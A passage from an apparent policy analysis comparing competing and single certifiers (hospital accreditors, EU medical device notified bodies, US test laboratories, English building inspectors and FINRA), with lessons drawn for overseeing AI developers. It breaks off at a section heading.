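Lam and colleagues also compared accredited hospitals with those that state agencies inspected. Mortality among medical patients was 10.2% at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-inspected ones (P = 0.03). The difference was not significant at their threshold of 0.0125, which they had set below the usual 0.05 because they were making four comparisons. Medical readmissions were significantly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher.

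Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, objected to the strict threshold and to the adjustment for how ill patients were. Both complaints have some force. Billing records contain little clinical detail, and 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, so they are hard to compare with large city hospitals. Pellegrini also argued that studies should measure what accreditation is designed to improve. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011) did so in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* and found that staff at Joint Commission hospitals followed recommended procedures more often. However, most of the authors worked for the Joint Commission, and its inspectors check whether staff follow procedures.

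Two later studies report results for DNV separately from the other accreditors. Kato and Zikos found that the death rate from chronic lung disease was 0.23 percentage points higher at DNV hospitals after adjusting for hospital characteristics. The heart failure death rate was higher at HFAP hospitals, but that difference disappeared after the adjustment. They warn that the lung disease result may reflect the health of people in the areas where DNV has more clients.

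Kayfes compared 946 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, all with at least 250 beds, on 24 measures. Only the heart failure death rate differed significantly, at 11.1% for Joint Commission hospitals and 11.7% for DNV hospitals. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level, at least one significant difference would appear by chance 71% of the time. The average federal star rating was 3.0 in both groups.

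Although the differences were small, Joint Commission hospitals had lower death rates on all six of the conditions and operations in Kayfes's mortality group, while DNV hospitals had lower infection rates on five of six measures. Kato and Zikos also found a hint of fewer bloodstream infections at DNV hospitals. Perhaps DNV's emphasis on routine procedure helps prevent infections. But apart from limiting bed numbers, Kayfes did not adjust for differences between hospitals, and the Joint Commission accredits more teaching hospitals, which tend to have lower death rates anyway. The pattern is therefore a poor basis for choosing an accreditor, though it does justify a better study.

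Inspection itself seems to affect care, at least briefly. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, examined admissions at 1,984 hospitals around Joint Commission visits. According to Lam and colleagues' summary, deaths fell during the week of the inspection and then returned to their earlier level. If the benefit lasts only as long as the visit, a hospital would have one better week in every 52 with annual inspections, and one in every 78 to 156 on the Joint Commission's schedule. That difference would be too small to detect in a study of yearly death rates.

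The outcomes may therefore be similar because the accreditors are equally strict, or because accreditation affects these outcomes too little for laxity to show up in them. The small gap between accredited and state-inspected hospitals makes the second explanation quite plausible. None of these studies tested whether the Joint Commission itself changed after DNV arrived, the question Becker and Milbourn asked about Moody's and S&P. The studies show no sign that competition harmed patients, but they would probably not have detected a moderate decline in strictness.

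### Seven hundred requirements fewer

The AHA reported that in June 2025 the Joint Commission announced a streamlined process that removes 714 requirements from its hospital program. A critic of competition might see this as the start of a contest among accreditors to loosen their standards.

The federal minimum limits how far such a race could go. According to CMS, an accreditor must give it reasonable assurance that the accreditor's requirements are at least as stringent as Medicare's own conditions. If CMS enforces this, the Joint Commission can drop duplicate and extra requirements but not Medicare's conditions. Rating agencies have no equivalent limit, since no law fixes the lowest standard for an A. However, the federal minimum applies only to written requirements, and an inspector can apply an adequate rule carelessly, so the disparity rates matter more than the number of requirements.

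Efficiency is a reasonable explanation for the cuts. Hospitals have had similar patient outcomes under accreditors with different rulebooks, so many of the Joint Commission's additional requirements may have taken up staff time without saving lives. That argument works for routine care, where deaths are common enough to count, but it has little bearing on rules meant to prevent hospital fires, which are rare.

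Competition may also have pushed the Joint Commission to make accreditation cheaper and easier, although a rival with roughly a tenth of the market exerts limited pressure. The Joint Commission may also have been preparing for new rules from CMS, which was pushing in a similar direction. In 2024, CMS had proposed bringing accreditors' work closer to Medicare's own standards and to state inspections.

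DNV's hospitals could serve as a control group for judging whether the Joint Commission's cuts were lax or efficient, because the cuts did not apply to them. The number of deleted requirements can't settle that question. If the Joint Commission's inspectors begin to miss serious deficiencies more often, or if complaints and infections rise at its hospitals relative to DNV's, the cuts were more likely lax. If neither happens, they were probably efficient. Kayfes's figures can't be used for this comparison because most of the death and readmission data end in June 2023.

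### New rules on conflicts of interest

Accreditors also sell advice. In 2008 HealthBlawg noted that hospitals paid the Joint Commission for inspections and could also buy its consulting services to prepare for them. Consulting fees can reward an accreditor for a favorable verdict, as could Arthur Andersen's alleged side contracts with Enron.

CMS proposed restrictions in February 2024. Besides consulting, it was concerned about accreditors that had given advance notice of inspections, according to Slater (2026), in *CMS Finalizes Accrediting Organization Standards*, and about providers that had kept their accreditation after Medicare expelled them, according to Credentialing Resource Center's *CMS issues final rule to enhance AO oversight*. The proposal also included public correction plans for accreditors that performed poorly, according to Healthcare Finance News.

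The rule became final in June 2026 and takes effect on 16 June 2027, according to GAO's *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026). It limits the paid consulting that accreditors may do for facilities they accredit and restricts conflicts of interest among accreditors' owners and staff, according to CMS's fact sheet (2026). It also updates the validation system and brings accreditors' inspections closer to those of state agencies. The Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *CMS Issues Final Rule to Strengthen Oversight of Health Care Accrediting Organizations* adds that inspectors will need more training.

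CMS estimates that the rule will cost $2.6 million a year. Accreditors oversee more than 9,000 healthcare providers and suppliers, according to a CMS press release (2026), so that is less than $300 for each. The cost is low partly because the rule keeps the basic arrangement, in which hospitals choose their accreditor and pay it directly.

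## Notified bodies, test laboratories and building inspectors

Every American hospital accreditor answers to the same federal agency. Europe's medical device certifiers used to answer only to the national authority that had licensed them, although their certificates were valid in every member state. After a fraud involving breast implants, the European Union (EU) reduced the number of certifiers and supervised the rest more closely. The United States, where one laboratory dominated product testing, let in competitors but held them all to the same technical standards. England allowed builders to choose between council and private inspectors, but ended that choice for tall residential buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire.

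### How a device maker picks its certifier

A company that wants to sell a pacemaker or a hip implant in the EU must put a CE mark on it, which declares that the device meets EU law. The law sorts devices into four risk classes, and nearly every device above the lowest class needs a certificate from a notified body. The maker can choose any body licensed for that type of device, in any member state. The two agree on a fee and sign a contract. The notified body then audits the maker's quality system, reviews the technical files and clinical evidence for the riskier devices, and issues a certificate valid throughout the European market.

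A certificate from the most lenient notified body is therefore worth as much to the maker as one from the strictest, just as one garage's certificate was as good as another's to a New York driver. The national authorities also had mixed incentives, because a country that licensed a lax notified body kept the jobs and the fees, while patients all over Europe used the devices that body certified.

The European medical technology market is big enough for many certifiers. It has more than 38,000 companies, about 90% of them small or medium-sized, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

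### The implants that nobody tested

In 2010 it emerged that the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling breast implants with industrial rather than medical-grade silicone, as Bristows' *Case Analysis* (2017) recounts. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP's implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015). TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, had certified that the implants met the safety rules.

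TÜV Rheinland has always maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). PIP's staff knew when the auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone beforehand. An auditor could have exposed the fraud by taking an implant from a hospital shelf and sending it to a laboratory, but the law did not routinely require this.

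French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland should pay damages. In 2013 a court held it liable, reasoning that a notified body takes on a public role and guarantees that a certified product meets a recognised safety standard (CMS, *French PIP/TÜV decision*). An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages. France's highest court ordered a retrial in 2018, according to AFP's *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018). TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* reports that the Paris court rejected many claims but held the company partly liable, because some evidence could have led it to take further measures from September 2006. PIP kept selling implants for more than three years after that date.

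The EU's Court of Justice had considered the same question in February 2017. It confirmed that notified bodies exist to protect patients but left national courts to decide whether patients can sue them (Palmer and Campbell 2017, *Defective medical devices*). It also held that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or make unannounced visits, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules.

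The PIP case is weak evidence of certificate shopping, though critics of competition often cite it, because PIP got its certificate by deceiving its certifier. A single European body that announced its visits and never tested an implant would have missed the same fraud. Competition may still have contributed, because notified bodies had no commercial reason to do more than the law required. One that made surprise visits would have cost more than its rivals and made its clients nervous.

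*Buying Truth in a Competitive Market* (Xu, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2013) gives a reason to doubt that making certifiers pay for such failures would help. In its model, firms can't do business without a certificate, and competition drives certifiers' profits to zero. Fining certifiers for missing a client's lie then raises the price of every audit without improving accuracy, whereas punishing the managers who lied works well. However, the model treats each auditor's skill as fixed, so it leaves out the main way liability could help, by giving auditors a reason to look harder. The Paris ruling is also narrower than the fines in the model, because it makes certifiers pay for ignoring warning signs, which a careful certifier can avoid doing.

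### A fake hip and the joint inspections

In 2012 reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* tested the EU's certifiers by presenting an invented hip implant to 14 of its 78 notified bodies. They modelled the implant, a large metal-on-metal design, on one that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012). The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer and travelled as far as an office block in Seoul (Cohen, *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, 2012).

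Notified bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic provisionally approved the hip implant. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* reports that one representative said they were on the manufacturer's side, not the patients', and that the fee depended on whether the device passed. Two bodies in Turkey, which also issues CE certificates, offered to relax their requirements to speed up the process, according to Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business*.

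These were offers and provisional approvals, not certificates. SGS, one of the companies involved, told the *Telegraph* that its technical review would have found the problem and prevented the hip from being certified. The reporters chose which bodies to approach, so the results can't be used to estimate what share of the 78 were lax.

But a maker that wants an easy certificate needs to find only one lax certifier. If 90% of certifiers are strict and a maker asks 14 at random, it has a 77% chance of finding at least one that is lax. Raising the average standard of certifiers does little for safety when makers can choose their certifier, because the makers of the worst devices will go to the laxest one. A supervisor has to find the laxest certifiers and reform or close them.

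Europe responded with joint assessments, in which inspectors from other countries and the Commission join a notified body's national authority in examining it. A voluntary program started in January 2013, according to Maxwell's *Joint assessments of EU medtech notified bodies showing results*. That September, the Commission also clarified the criteria that notified bodies must meet and the tasks they must carry out during audits, according to EUbusiness's *Improving the safety of medical devices* (2013). The Commission told them to visit every client unannounced at least once every three years.

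Foreign inspectors have no local employer to protect, so joint assessments directly address the national authorities' mixed incentives. FDAnews' *Report Shows Strides in Implementing EU Joint Action Plan on Devices* says that one of the first five mandatory assessments led to a negative decision about the certifier. Some notified bodies lost their licenses, others gave up device work, and within about five years fewer than 60 remained.

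The effect on patient safety is less clear. In its own evaluation, the Commission concludes that the newer rules have improved the safety and performance of devices, but acknowledges that incomplete and unevenly assessed clinical evidence makes it harder to show that the rules have met their safety objectives.

### A queue, followed by layoffs

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021, went much further. Every notified body had to apply for a new license, and makers had to get new certificates, backed by stronger clinical evidence, for devices already on sale. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2023* (2024), published by the notified bodies' trade association, shows how the system started. Its figures for applications and certificates are running totals for the association's members, who made up most of the licensed bodies.

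| End of year | Bodies licensed under the new rules | Applications received | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18 | 1,661 | 180 |
| 2021 | 25 | 4,666 | 892 |
| 2022 | 36 | 9,615 | 2,439 |
| 2023 | 42 | 14,539 | 4,873 |

By the end of 2022, members had issued one certificate for every four applications. The Commission blames the shortage on the small number of licensed bodies at the start, stricter requirements and manufacturers who were not ready. Hospitals risked losing devices they depended on, so the EU gave manufacturers until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk class, to get their new certificates.

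By February 2026, the 52 notified bodies for medical devices had issued about 18,000 certificates for about 33,000 applications. These figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey that every licensed body answered. The totals don't correspond one to one, because a single application can lead to several certificates and many applications concern changes to existing ones. Waiting times were still long. Among bodies that had issued certificates covering both the quality system and a product, 51% took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and 41% took longer.

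The number of licenses also overstated the choice that makers had. Thirteen of the 52 bodies had never issued a certificate of this kind.

Yet the certifiers were running out of work. *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that they cut their assessment staff by 8% and their subcontractors by 21% in 2025. Team-NB warned that some might have to close. Its members' total number of certificates rose by about 5,200 in 2025, compared with about 5,600 the year before. The longer deadlines had allowed manufacturers to postpone their applications, and Team-NB expects submissions to keep falling until the EU votes on its next reform. A study for the Commission, cited by Eglovitch, found that more than half of the EU's device companies had also cut their product ranges.

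Long waits alongside layoffs suggest that a shortage of certifiers is no longer the main cause of delay. In the February survey, only 14 of the 52 bodies said more than half of the applications they received were complete. Bodies had refused just 3% of all applications, and a lack of their own staff accounted for about 6% of the reasons they gave. Most of the other reasons were also administrative, such as an incomplete file or a device outside the scope of the body's license, so the refusal rate is a poor measure of how strict the bodies are.

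The layoffs show how much certifiers depend on lawmakers' deadlines. Team-NB says a new assessor needs 12 to 18 months of training, so a certifier that dismisses staff when a deadline moves can't quickly replace them when the work returns. Any organization that has to train specialists to test AI models would have the same problem.

### Faster certificates

In May 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/977* (2026) set limits of 120 days for a notified body to audit a quality system, 90 days to assess a product and 20 days to decide. The audit and product assessment usually run side by side, so the maximum from contract to certificate is around 140 days. The clock stops while the body waits for answers from the maker, up to four times in each assessment, so some makers will wait much longer.

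Notified bodies must also publish how long their assessments take and how their final charges compare with their quotations, so that makers can compare them. Nobody has to publish how often each body's certified devices later turned out to be dangerous, so the new figures help fast certifiers but not strict ones. Requiring both kinds of figures would have been better, although serious device failures may be too rare for a fair comparison of small certifiers.

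The Commission's December 2025 proposal is much broader. It would strengthen oversight of the certifiers in one respect. Joint teams with experts from other countries would check each notified body at least every two years after licensing it. But the proposal would drop the full reassessment of each body every five years, and it would loosen the certifiers' oversight of makers. Certificates would no longer expire after five years. For medium-risk devices, the body would examine the file of one representative device for a whole group, or for a company's entire range. It could replace site visits with remote audits, and would make unannounced visits only "for-cause".

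That last change goes against the main lesson of PIP, which is that a surprise visit is most valuable when the certifier suspects nothing. PIP's records looked acceptable, and so did its factory on the days when it expected the auditors. If the Paris court is right about the evidence available in 2006, such a rule might have allowed a surprise visit to PIP that year, but only if TÜV Rheinland had understood what the evidence meant. The Commission estimates that its proposal would save a combined total of more than €3 billion a year, and a small number of random visits would surely use up little of that.

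The Commission would also gain the power to set notified bodies' fees. But European manufacturers would still choose their certifier, unlike Gujarat's plants. With fees fixed, certifiers may compete harder on speed or leniency, as New York's garages apparently did.

The reform is not yet law. In June 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, still had work to do to reach a common position, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee backed the reform on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, after which it could begin negotiations with the Council.

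The committee also wants notified bodies to rely more on one another's earlier assessments and audits. This would save makers from submitting the same documents twice, but it would also spread one body's mistakes to the next, which weakens one of the main arguments for having several certifiers.

### Notified bodies for AI

The EU's AI Act also uses notified bodies, but for a fairly narrow group of products. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside assessment applies in some circumstances to high-risk biometric systems, and to AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws. General-purpose models, such as those of frontier developers, fall under the Commission's AI Office instead.

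Each member state must name an authority that assesses and licenses these bodies. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before the deadline of 2 August 2025. The European Commission later also reported delays in designating the bodies themselves. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It is unclear how many bodies hold an AI Act license, and few companies have an urgent reason to hire one yet.

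The device reform could shrink this market before it opens by moving medical devices to the part of the AI Act's product list where most of the act's requirements do not apply directly. Some of the certifiers best prepared to assess AI under the act already assess medical software, and they would lose an important reason to apply for a license. Europe may repeat what happened under the MDR, when certifiers waited for demand, makers waited for certifiers, and lawmakers postponed the deadline.

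### One rulebook for American laboratories

According to Xu and colleagues, fire insurers paid for UL's work until 1935, when UL became independent of them and started charging manufacturers. Even so, manufacturers never gained much power over UL. They suggest UL's near-monopoly, its culture and enlightened self-interest as possible reasons.

They also observe that manufacturers have not systematically complained about UL's prices or standards. This is some evidence that UL did not abuse its position, but it is not evidence that UL was strict, because manufacturers would have no reason to complain about a lenient laboratory.

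The government helped maintain UL's dominance. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, requires employers to use certified electrical equipment and several other kinds of certified product. Its early rules named UL and one other laboratory, Factory Mutual. MET Laboratories, a smaller competitor, went to court over this, and in 1988 OSHA created a process for any qualified laboratory to apply for recognition.

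About twenty organizations now have OSHA recognition, including UL, Intertek, CSA and the American arm of TÜV Rheinland. They must be independent of the manufacturers whose products they test and of the employers who use those products. They must also inspect factories after certification to check that new products still match the sample that passed. OSHA recognizes each laboratory only for particular test standards, and it treats all recognized laboratories' marks as equal for the products within their scope.

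A common standard limits what a laboratory can offer a client. If the standard sets a maximum temperature for the casing of a power tool, no laboratory can win business by allowing ten degrees more. A laboratory can still test carelessly, interpret an ambiguous clause leniently or inspect the factory less often than it should. A second laboratory can catch careless testing by repeating the measurement, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, but it cannot easily tell whether its rival's factory inspections were thorough.

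Most of the remaining competition is over price, speed and service, which is what OSHA wanted. The 1988 rule applied to the whole country at once, so there is no good comparison group of manufacturers without competing laboratories to show whether safety changed.

UL also wrote many of the standards that its rivals have to apply, and those rivals do not control the revisions. In 2022 UL separated standards development from testing. A nonprofit now develops the standards, and a company, UL Solutions, which sold shares to the public in 2024, does the testing. The separation makes it harder for UL to write rules that suit its own laboratory, but a listed company lacks the protection that Barnett sees in nonprofit ownership.

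Standards can't deal with a laboratory that has a reason to falsify results or pass on a client's designs. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, faced this problem with phones, routers and other electronics. Private laboratories test these devices, and private certification bodies approve most of those that need a certificate. The FCC has estimated that laboratories in China test about 75% of electronics.

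In May 2025 the FCC adopted rules against what it called "bad labs". The rules bar laboratories and certification bodies owned or controlled by companies or governments that the United States considers security threats. A 10% stake is enough to exclude them. In September 2025 the FCC began to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories with ties to the Chinese state.

A laboratory's ownership is much easier to check than its honesty. But the ownership rule will exclude some laboratories that test accurately, and a privately owned laboratory under informal pressure from its government might still qualify. The FCC also has to replace the capacity it loses. It can exclude seven laboratories because hundreds of others do similar work, whereas a supervisor with only three certifiers could hardly exclude one on suspicion.

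### Grenfell and the end of choice

Local councils did almost all building inspection in England until the Building Act 1984 let builders hire private "approved inspectors" instead. The first of these started work in 1985, and councils then had to compete with a growing number of private firms for work they had once received automatically. Councils and private firms applied the same national regulations.

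On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in combustible cladding. The building inspector was the local council, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, rather than a private firm. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that the council's building control department bore considerable responsibility for the building's dangerous condition because it had failed to check properly that the refurbishment complied with the regulations. The surveyor in charge had too much work and too little training for a project of this kind.

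Grenfell therefore cannot be explained simply by private inspectors wanting to please a client, but the inquiry still criticised competition. It found that approved inspectors' commercial interest in winning and keeping customers conflicted with their duty to the public, and that competing with them had given councils a similar conflict. It also criticised the National House Building Council, the largest private inspector, for being unwilling to upset its customers by revealing how widely builders were using combustible insulation on tall buildings.

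The certifiers of building products did no better. The British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private certifier, had certified the cladding panels used at Grenfell. Their manufacturer, Arconic, knew from its own tests that panels folded into boxes, or "cassettes", burned far more dangerously than flat panels riveted in place. Arconic did not give the BBA those results, and the certificate did not distinguish riveted panels from cassettes, the form used at Grenfell. The inquiry blamed Arconic for the deception, and the BBA for weak procedures and for being too ready to accommodate its clients.

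Celotex, which made most of the tower's insulation, had failed a large fire test early in 2014. It then passed a second test after adding fire-resistant boards to the rig, and did not mention the boards in its marketing. This is the problem of hidden attempts from the economic models, and it arose without Celotex needing to find a more lenient laboratory. The inquiry recommended two measures that would work with one certifier or several: manufacturers should give the certifier a product's full testing history, and certificates should include the results of all the tests that support them.

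The Building Safety Act 2022 had already stopped developers of "higher-risk" buildings from choosing who inspects them. These are buildings at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall that contain at least two homes, along with hospitals and care homes of that height while they are under construction. Since October 2023 a new public body, the Building Safety Regulator, has been in charge of inspecting them. Developers of other buildings can still choose between the council and a private firm, but individual inspectors must now register and show that they are competent.

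The new regulator was soon overwhelmed. It has 12 weeks to decide on the plans for a new high-rise, but by 2025 it was commonly taking more than twice as long. Builders complained that they could not tell what the regulator wanted, and the regulator complained that applications were poor, as Europe's notified bodies do. Ending the choice of inspector had removed a conflict of interest but had not increased the number of people qualified to check high-rises. The regulator lacked inspectors of its own and had to put together teams from councils and private firms.

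The government announced a faster process and more staff in June 2025, and in January 2026 it separated the regulator from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety agency where it had started.

The inquiry wanted the government to go further and create a single construction regulator that would also certify products. It also proposed an independent panel to consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should inspect buildings, and whether one national authority should do all the inspecting. In February 2025 the government accepted these recommendations at least in principle, and it later appointed Judith Hackitt, who had reviewed the building regulations after the fire, to lead the panel. Applying the ban on choosing an inspector to every house extension in England would be a far bigger task than taking over the inspection of high-rises, and the delays at the new regulator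 are a good reason to train the inspectors first.

### What each remedy would have caught

These histories involve four kinds of failure, and we can ask how each government's remedy would have handled all four, including those it was not designed for.

| Failure | Fewer, better-supervised certifiers | A common test standard | No choice of certifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifiers offer easy approval to win clients (fake hip) | Helps if the supervisor finds the lax ones | Limits what they can offer | Removes the motive |
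| The maker deceives its inspector (PIP) | Helps only with surprise visits or product tests | Helps only if it requires tests of goods already on sale | Little effect |
| The maker hides a failed test (cladding, insulation) | Helps only if makers must disclose every test | Helps only if makers must disclose every test | Little effect |
| The inspector is overstretched (Grenfell) | May make it worse at first | Little effect | May make it worse at first |

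Removing firms' choice of certifier is the strongest remedy for leniency caused by competition. But it does nothing about a deceitful manufacturer or an overworked inspector, the more direct causes of the PIP and Grenfell disasters. Unannounced visits, tests of products already on sale and full disclosure of test results would have helped more in those cases, and all three are compatible with competition.

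A common standard is probably the cheapest of these remedies, and it works well for power tools because engineers broadly agree on how hot a casing may get. It would help less with medical devices, where assessors have to judge whether a clinical study is convincing, and even less with AI models, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. When a standard leaves most of the decision to the certifier's judgement, certifiers can compete by being lenient without breaking the standard.

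Long queues formed in Europe and England but not in the United States, mainly because of the order in which each introduced its reforms. OSHA let UL and Factory Mutual carry on testing while their rivals applied for recognition, so manufacturers could always get their products tested. Europe made its certifiers qualify again just as manufacturers needed new certificates for existing products, and England put a regulator that was still hiring staff in charge of tall buildings. A stricter licensing system will nearly always begin with too few certifiers, so a government should license certifiers and let them train staff well before it makes their certificates compulsory.

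## The record of single bodies: FINRA and the nuclear operators' institute

Two American industries have each relied on a single private overseer for more than forty years. FINRA and its predecessor have policed securities brokers, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has inspected nuclear power stations. AI proposals usually cite FINRA, but the nuclear industry, in which a small group of companies runs a dangerous technology, looks more like frontier AI.

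### How brokers ended up with one association

The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) recounts that a group of investment banks formed a voluntary body, the Investment Bankers Conference, in 1936, but only 1,700 of the country's 6,000 securities dealers joined. Congress then passed the Maloney Act of 1938, which let dealers' associations register with the SEC and discipline their members. Lawmakers wanted to avoid the expense of a much larger federal agency.

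The act allowed any association that met its conditions to register, but for general brokerage only the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) ever did, in 1939. The main reason was that the law let an association make its members charge outsiders the same prices as the public. A dealer who stayed out therefore lost the discounts that members gave one another. Those discounts were worth most in the largest association, so dealers had little reason to start a second one.

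From 1964, the SEC itself supervised brokers who did not join the NASD. Congress ended this option in 1983 by making membership of a registered association compulsory for nearly all brokers. Comparing the two groups' records might have shown whether a private or a public overseer did better, but firms had chosen their own overseer, so any difference would have been hard to interpret.

By 2004 the main complaint was duplication. Stock exchanges were SROs too, and a large broker could answer to several of them, each with its own rules and inspectors. The SEC's paper compared several ways to reorganize the system, including these three.

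| Design | Who would oversee brokers | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing hybrid | Several SROs, with each broker choosing one | Competition keeps the SROs responsive | Brokers could switch to escape discipline |
| Hybrid | One SRO, while exchanges police their own trading | One rulebook for brokers | Some rules concern both brokers and trading |
| Universal | One SRO for brokers and exchanges | One body holds all the trading data | Size and lack of rivals could make it unresponsive |

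The competing hybrid is close to what AI laws call licensed verification. To make it work, the SEC suggested limiting how often brokers could change SROs, or charging them to change, but noted that such barriers would also weaken competition. It expected to have to approve the SROs' fees and check that price-cutting had not left them short of money, and it considered giving them all the same rules. Doing all this would be nearly as much work for a supervisor as regulating the brokers itself. The SEC's paper admitted that its comparisons were speculative, since nobody had tried most of the designs.

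In 2007 the industry adopted a structure close to the hybrid. The NASD merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to form FINRA. About 200 large firms that had been regulated by both now had one regulator. Members had to approve the change, and the NASD offered each $35,000 from the expected savings.

### What FINRA does and who controls it

FINRA oversees about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people, at no cost to taxpayers, according to its *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). In 2025 it carried out 970 routine examinations, about three for every ten firms, and worked on more than 6,500 examinations and investigations opened for a specific cause. It barred 187 people from the industry, suspended 235 and expelled one firm.

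FINRA's work takes a large organization. Its *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) lists planned operating expenses of $1.22 billion, about 10% less than in the 2025 budget. FINRA had more than 4,000 employees before it offered them buyouts in 2025. About two-thirds of its revenue comes from fees based on firms' income, trading volume and number of brokers, and another quarter comes from charges for services such as registration and examinations.

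Fines are a small part of FINRA's income. It imposed $74.2 million in fines in 2025, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. It leaves fines out of its budget forecasts and does not consider them when it sets pay. That is a sensible precaution, because a regulator that depended on fines would benefit financially when its members broke the rules.

FINRA's board includes both industry and public governors, and the by-laws require the public governors to be in the majority. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms.

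The SEC approves FINRA's new rules, can rewrite or delete existing ones, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties. It can also remove FINRA's officers or revoke its registration. Revocation is hardly a usable threat, because it would leave every broker without the association they are required to belong to.

The SEC has shown, however, that it can punish a single body without closing it. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the stock market the NASD owned, almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC brought proceedings against the NASD over collusion among these dealers. It found that the dealers greatly influenced the district committees that decided whether to start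 disciplinary cases.

The settlement forced the NASD to change its governance and separate regulation from running the market. The NASD also agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. So penalties short of closure can work, but these came about because two academics examined public price data. The NASD, which was responsible for watching the dealers, had not warned of the problem, and it had no competitor that could have done so.

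### Madoff and Stanford

FINRA's worst failures involved two frauds exposed within months of each other. Bernard Madoff reported fake investment returns to his clients for decades, until his arrest in December 2008. Allen Stanford used his American brokerage to sell about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua. A committee of FINRA's board reviewed both cases in 2009.

The committee found that between 2003 and 2005 at least five sources had given FINRA credible warnings that Stanford's certificates might be fraudulent. The staff were slow to act, partly because they doubted that deposits in a foreign bank counted as securities and so fell within their authority. Madoff had a brokerage that FINRA inspected regularly, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business, which FINRA had no power to inspect. Even so, the committee concluded that examiners came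 across facts they should have pursued.

FINRA's defense is that Congress set the limits of its authority in the wrong place, and it asked for authority over investment advisers. Those limits explain much of the Madoff case. They are a weaker excuse in the Stanford case, because FINRA's staff knew that Stanford's own brokers were selling the certificates.

These cases do not show that a government agency would have done better. The SEC also had authority over both men's businesses, with wider powers than FINRA, and failed for years to stop either fraud. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff over 16 years, and that its examiners in Texas had suspected Stanford of fraud since 1997.

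### Brokers who offend again

Routine misconduct is easier to measure than major frauds. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, 2019) followed every registered financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. It found that 7% had a record of misconduct, and that the share exceeded 15% at some of the largest firms. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers caught lost their jobs, but 44% of those who did found work in the industry within a year, often at firms where misconduct was already common.

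One might expect a body that can bar people from an industry to stop this, but the figures need careful reading. Most of the misconduct consisted of customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award, and a firm may settle a weak complaint to save legal costs. A broker who has settled one dispute does not necessarily deserve a lifetime ban. FINRA can also point out that the study depended on BrokerCheck, its own public database of brokers' records, which few other professions can match. Since 2022, FINRA's rules have let it require firms with unusually bad records to set money aside.

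The database is incomplete, though, because brokers can ask arbitrators to erase customers' complaints from it. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied more than 6,000 such requests in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021). Arbitrators granted most of those they decided, and brokers who had won an erasure were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. At many hearings only the broker presented a case, because the customer had already settled and had no reason to attend.

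FINRA replied that independent arbitrators make these decisions and that a court has to confirm them. It also tightened the process in October 2023. Three specially trained arbitrators, chosen at random, must now all agree, and state regulators can take part. Random selection, which the Gujarat trial also used, prevents the broker from influencing who hears the case. But researchers and investors' lawyers had criticized the old process for years before FINRA changed it.

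A compulsory single body does not stop people from shopping for a lenient overseer if they can leave its jurisdiction. Honigsberg, Edwin Hu and Robert Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, found that brokers with bad records often leave FINRA's oversight and continue as insurance agents or investment advisers under regulators with different standards. An AI developer might similarly move a release to another country or describe a product so that it falls outside the rules.

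### Getting looser without a competitor

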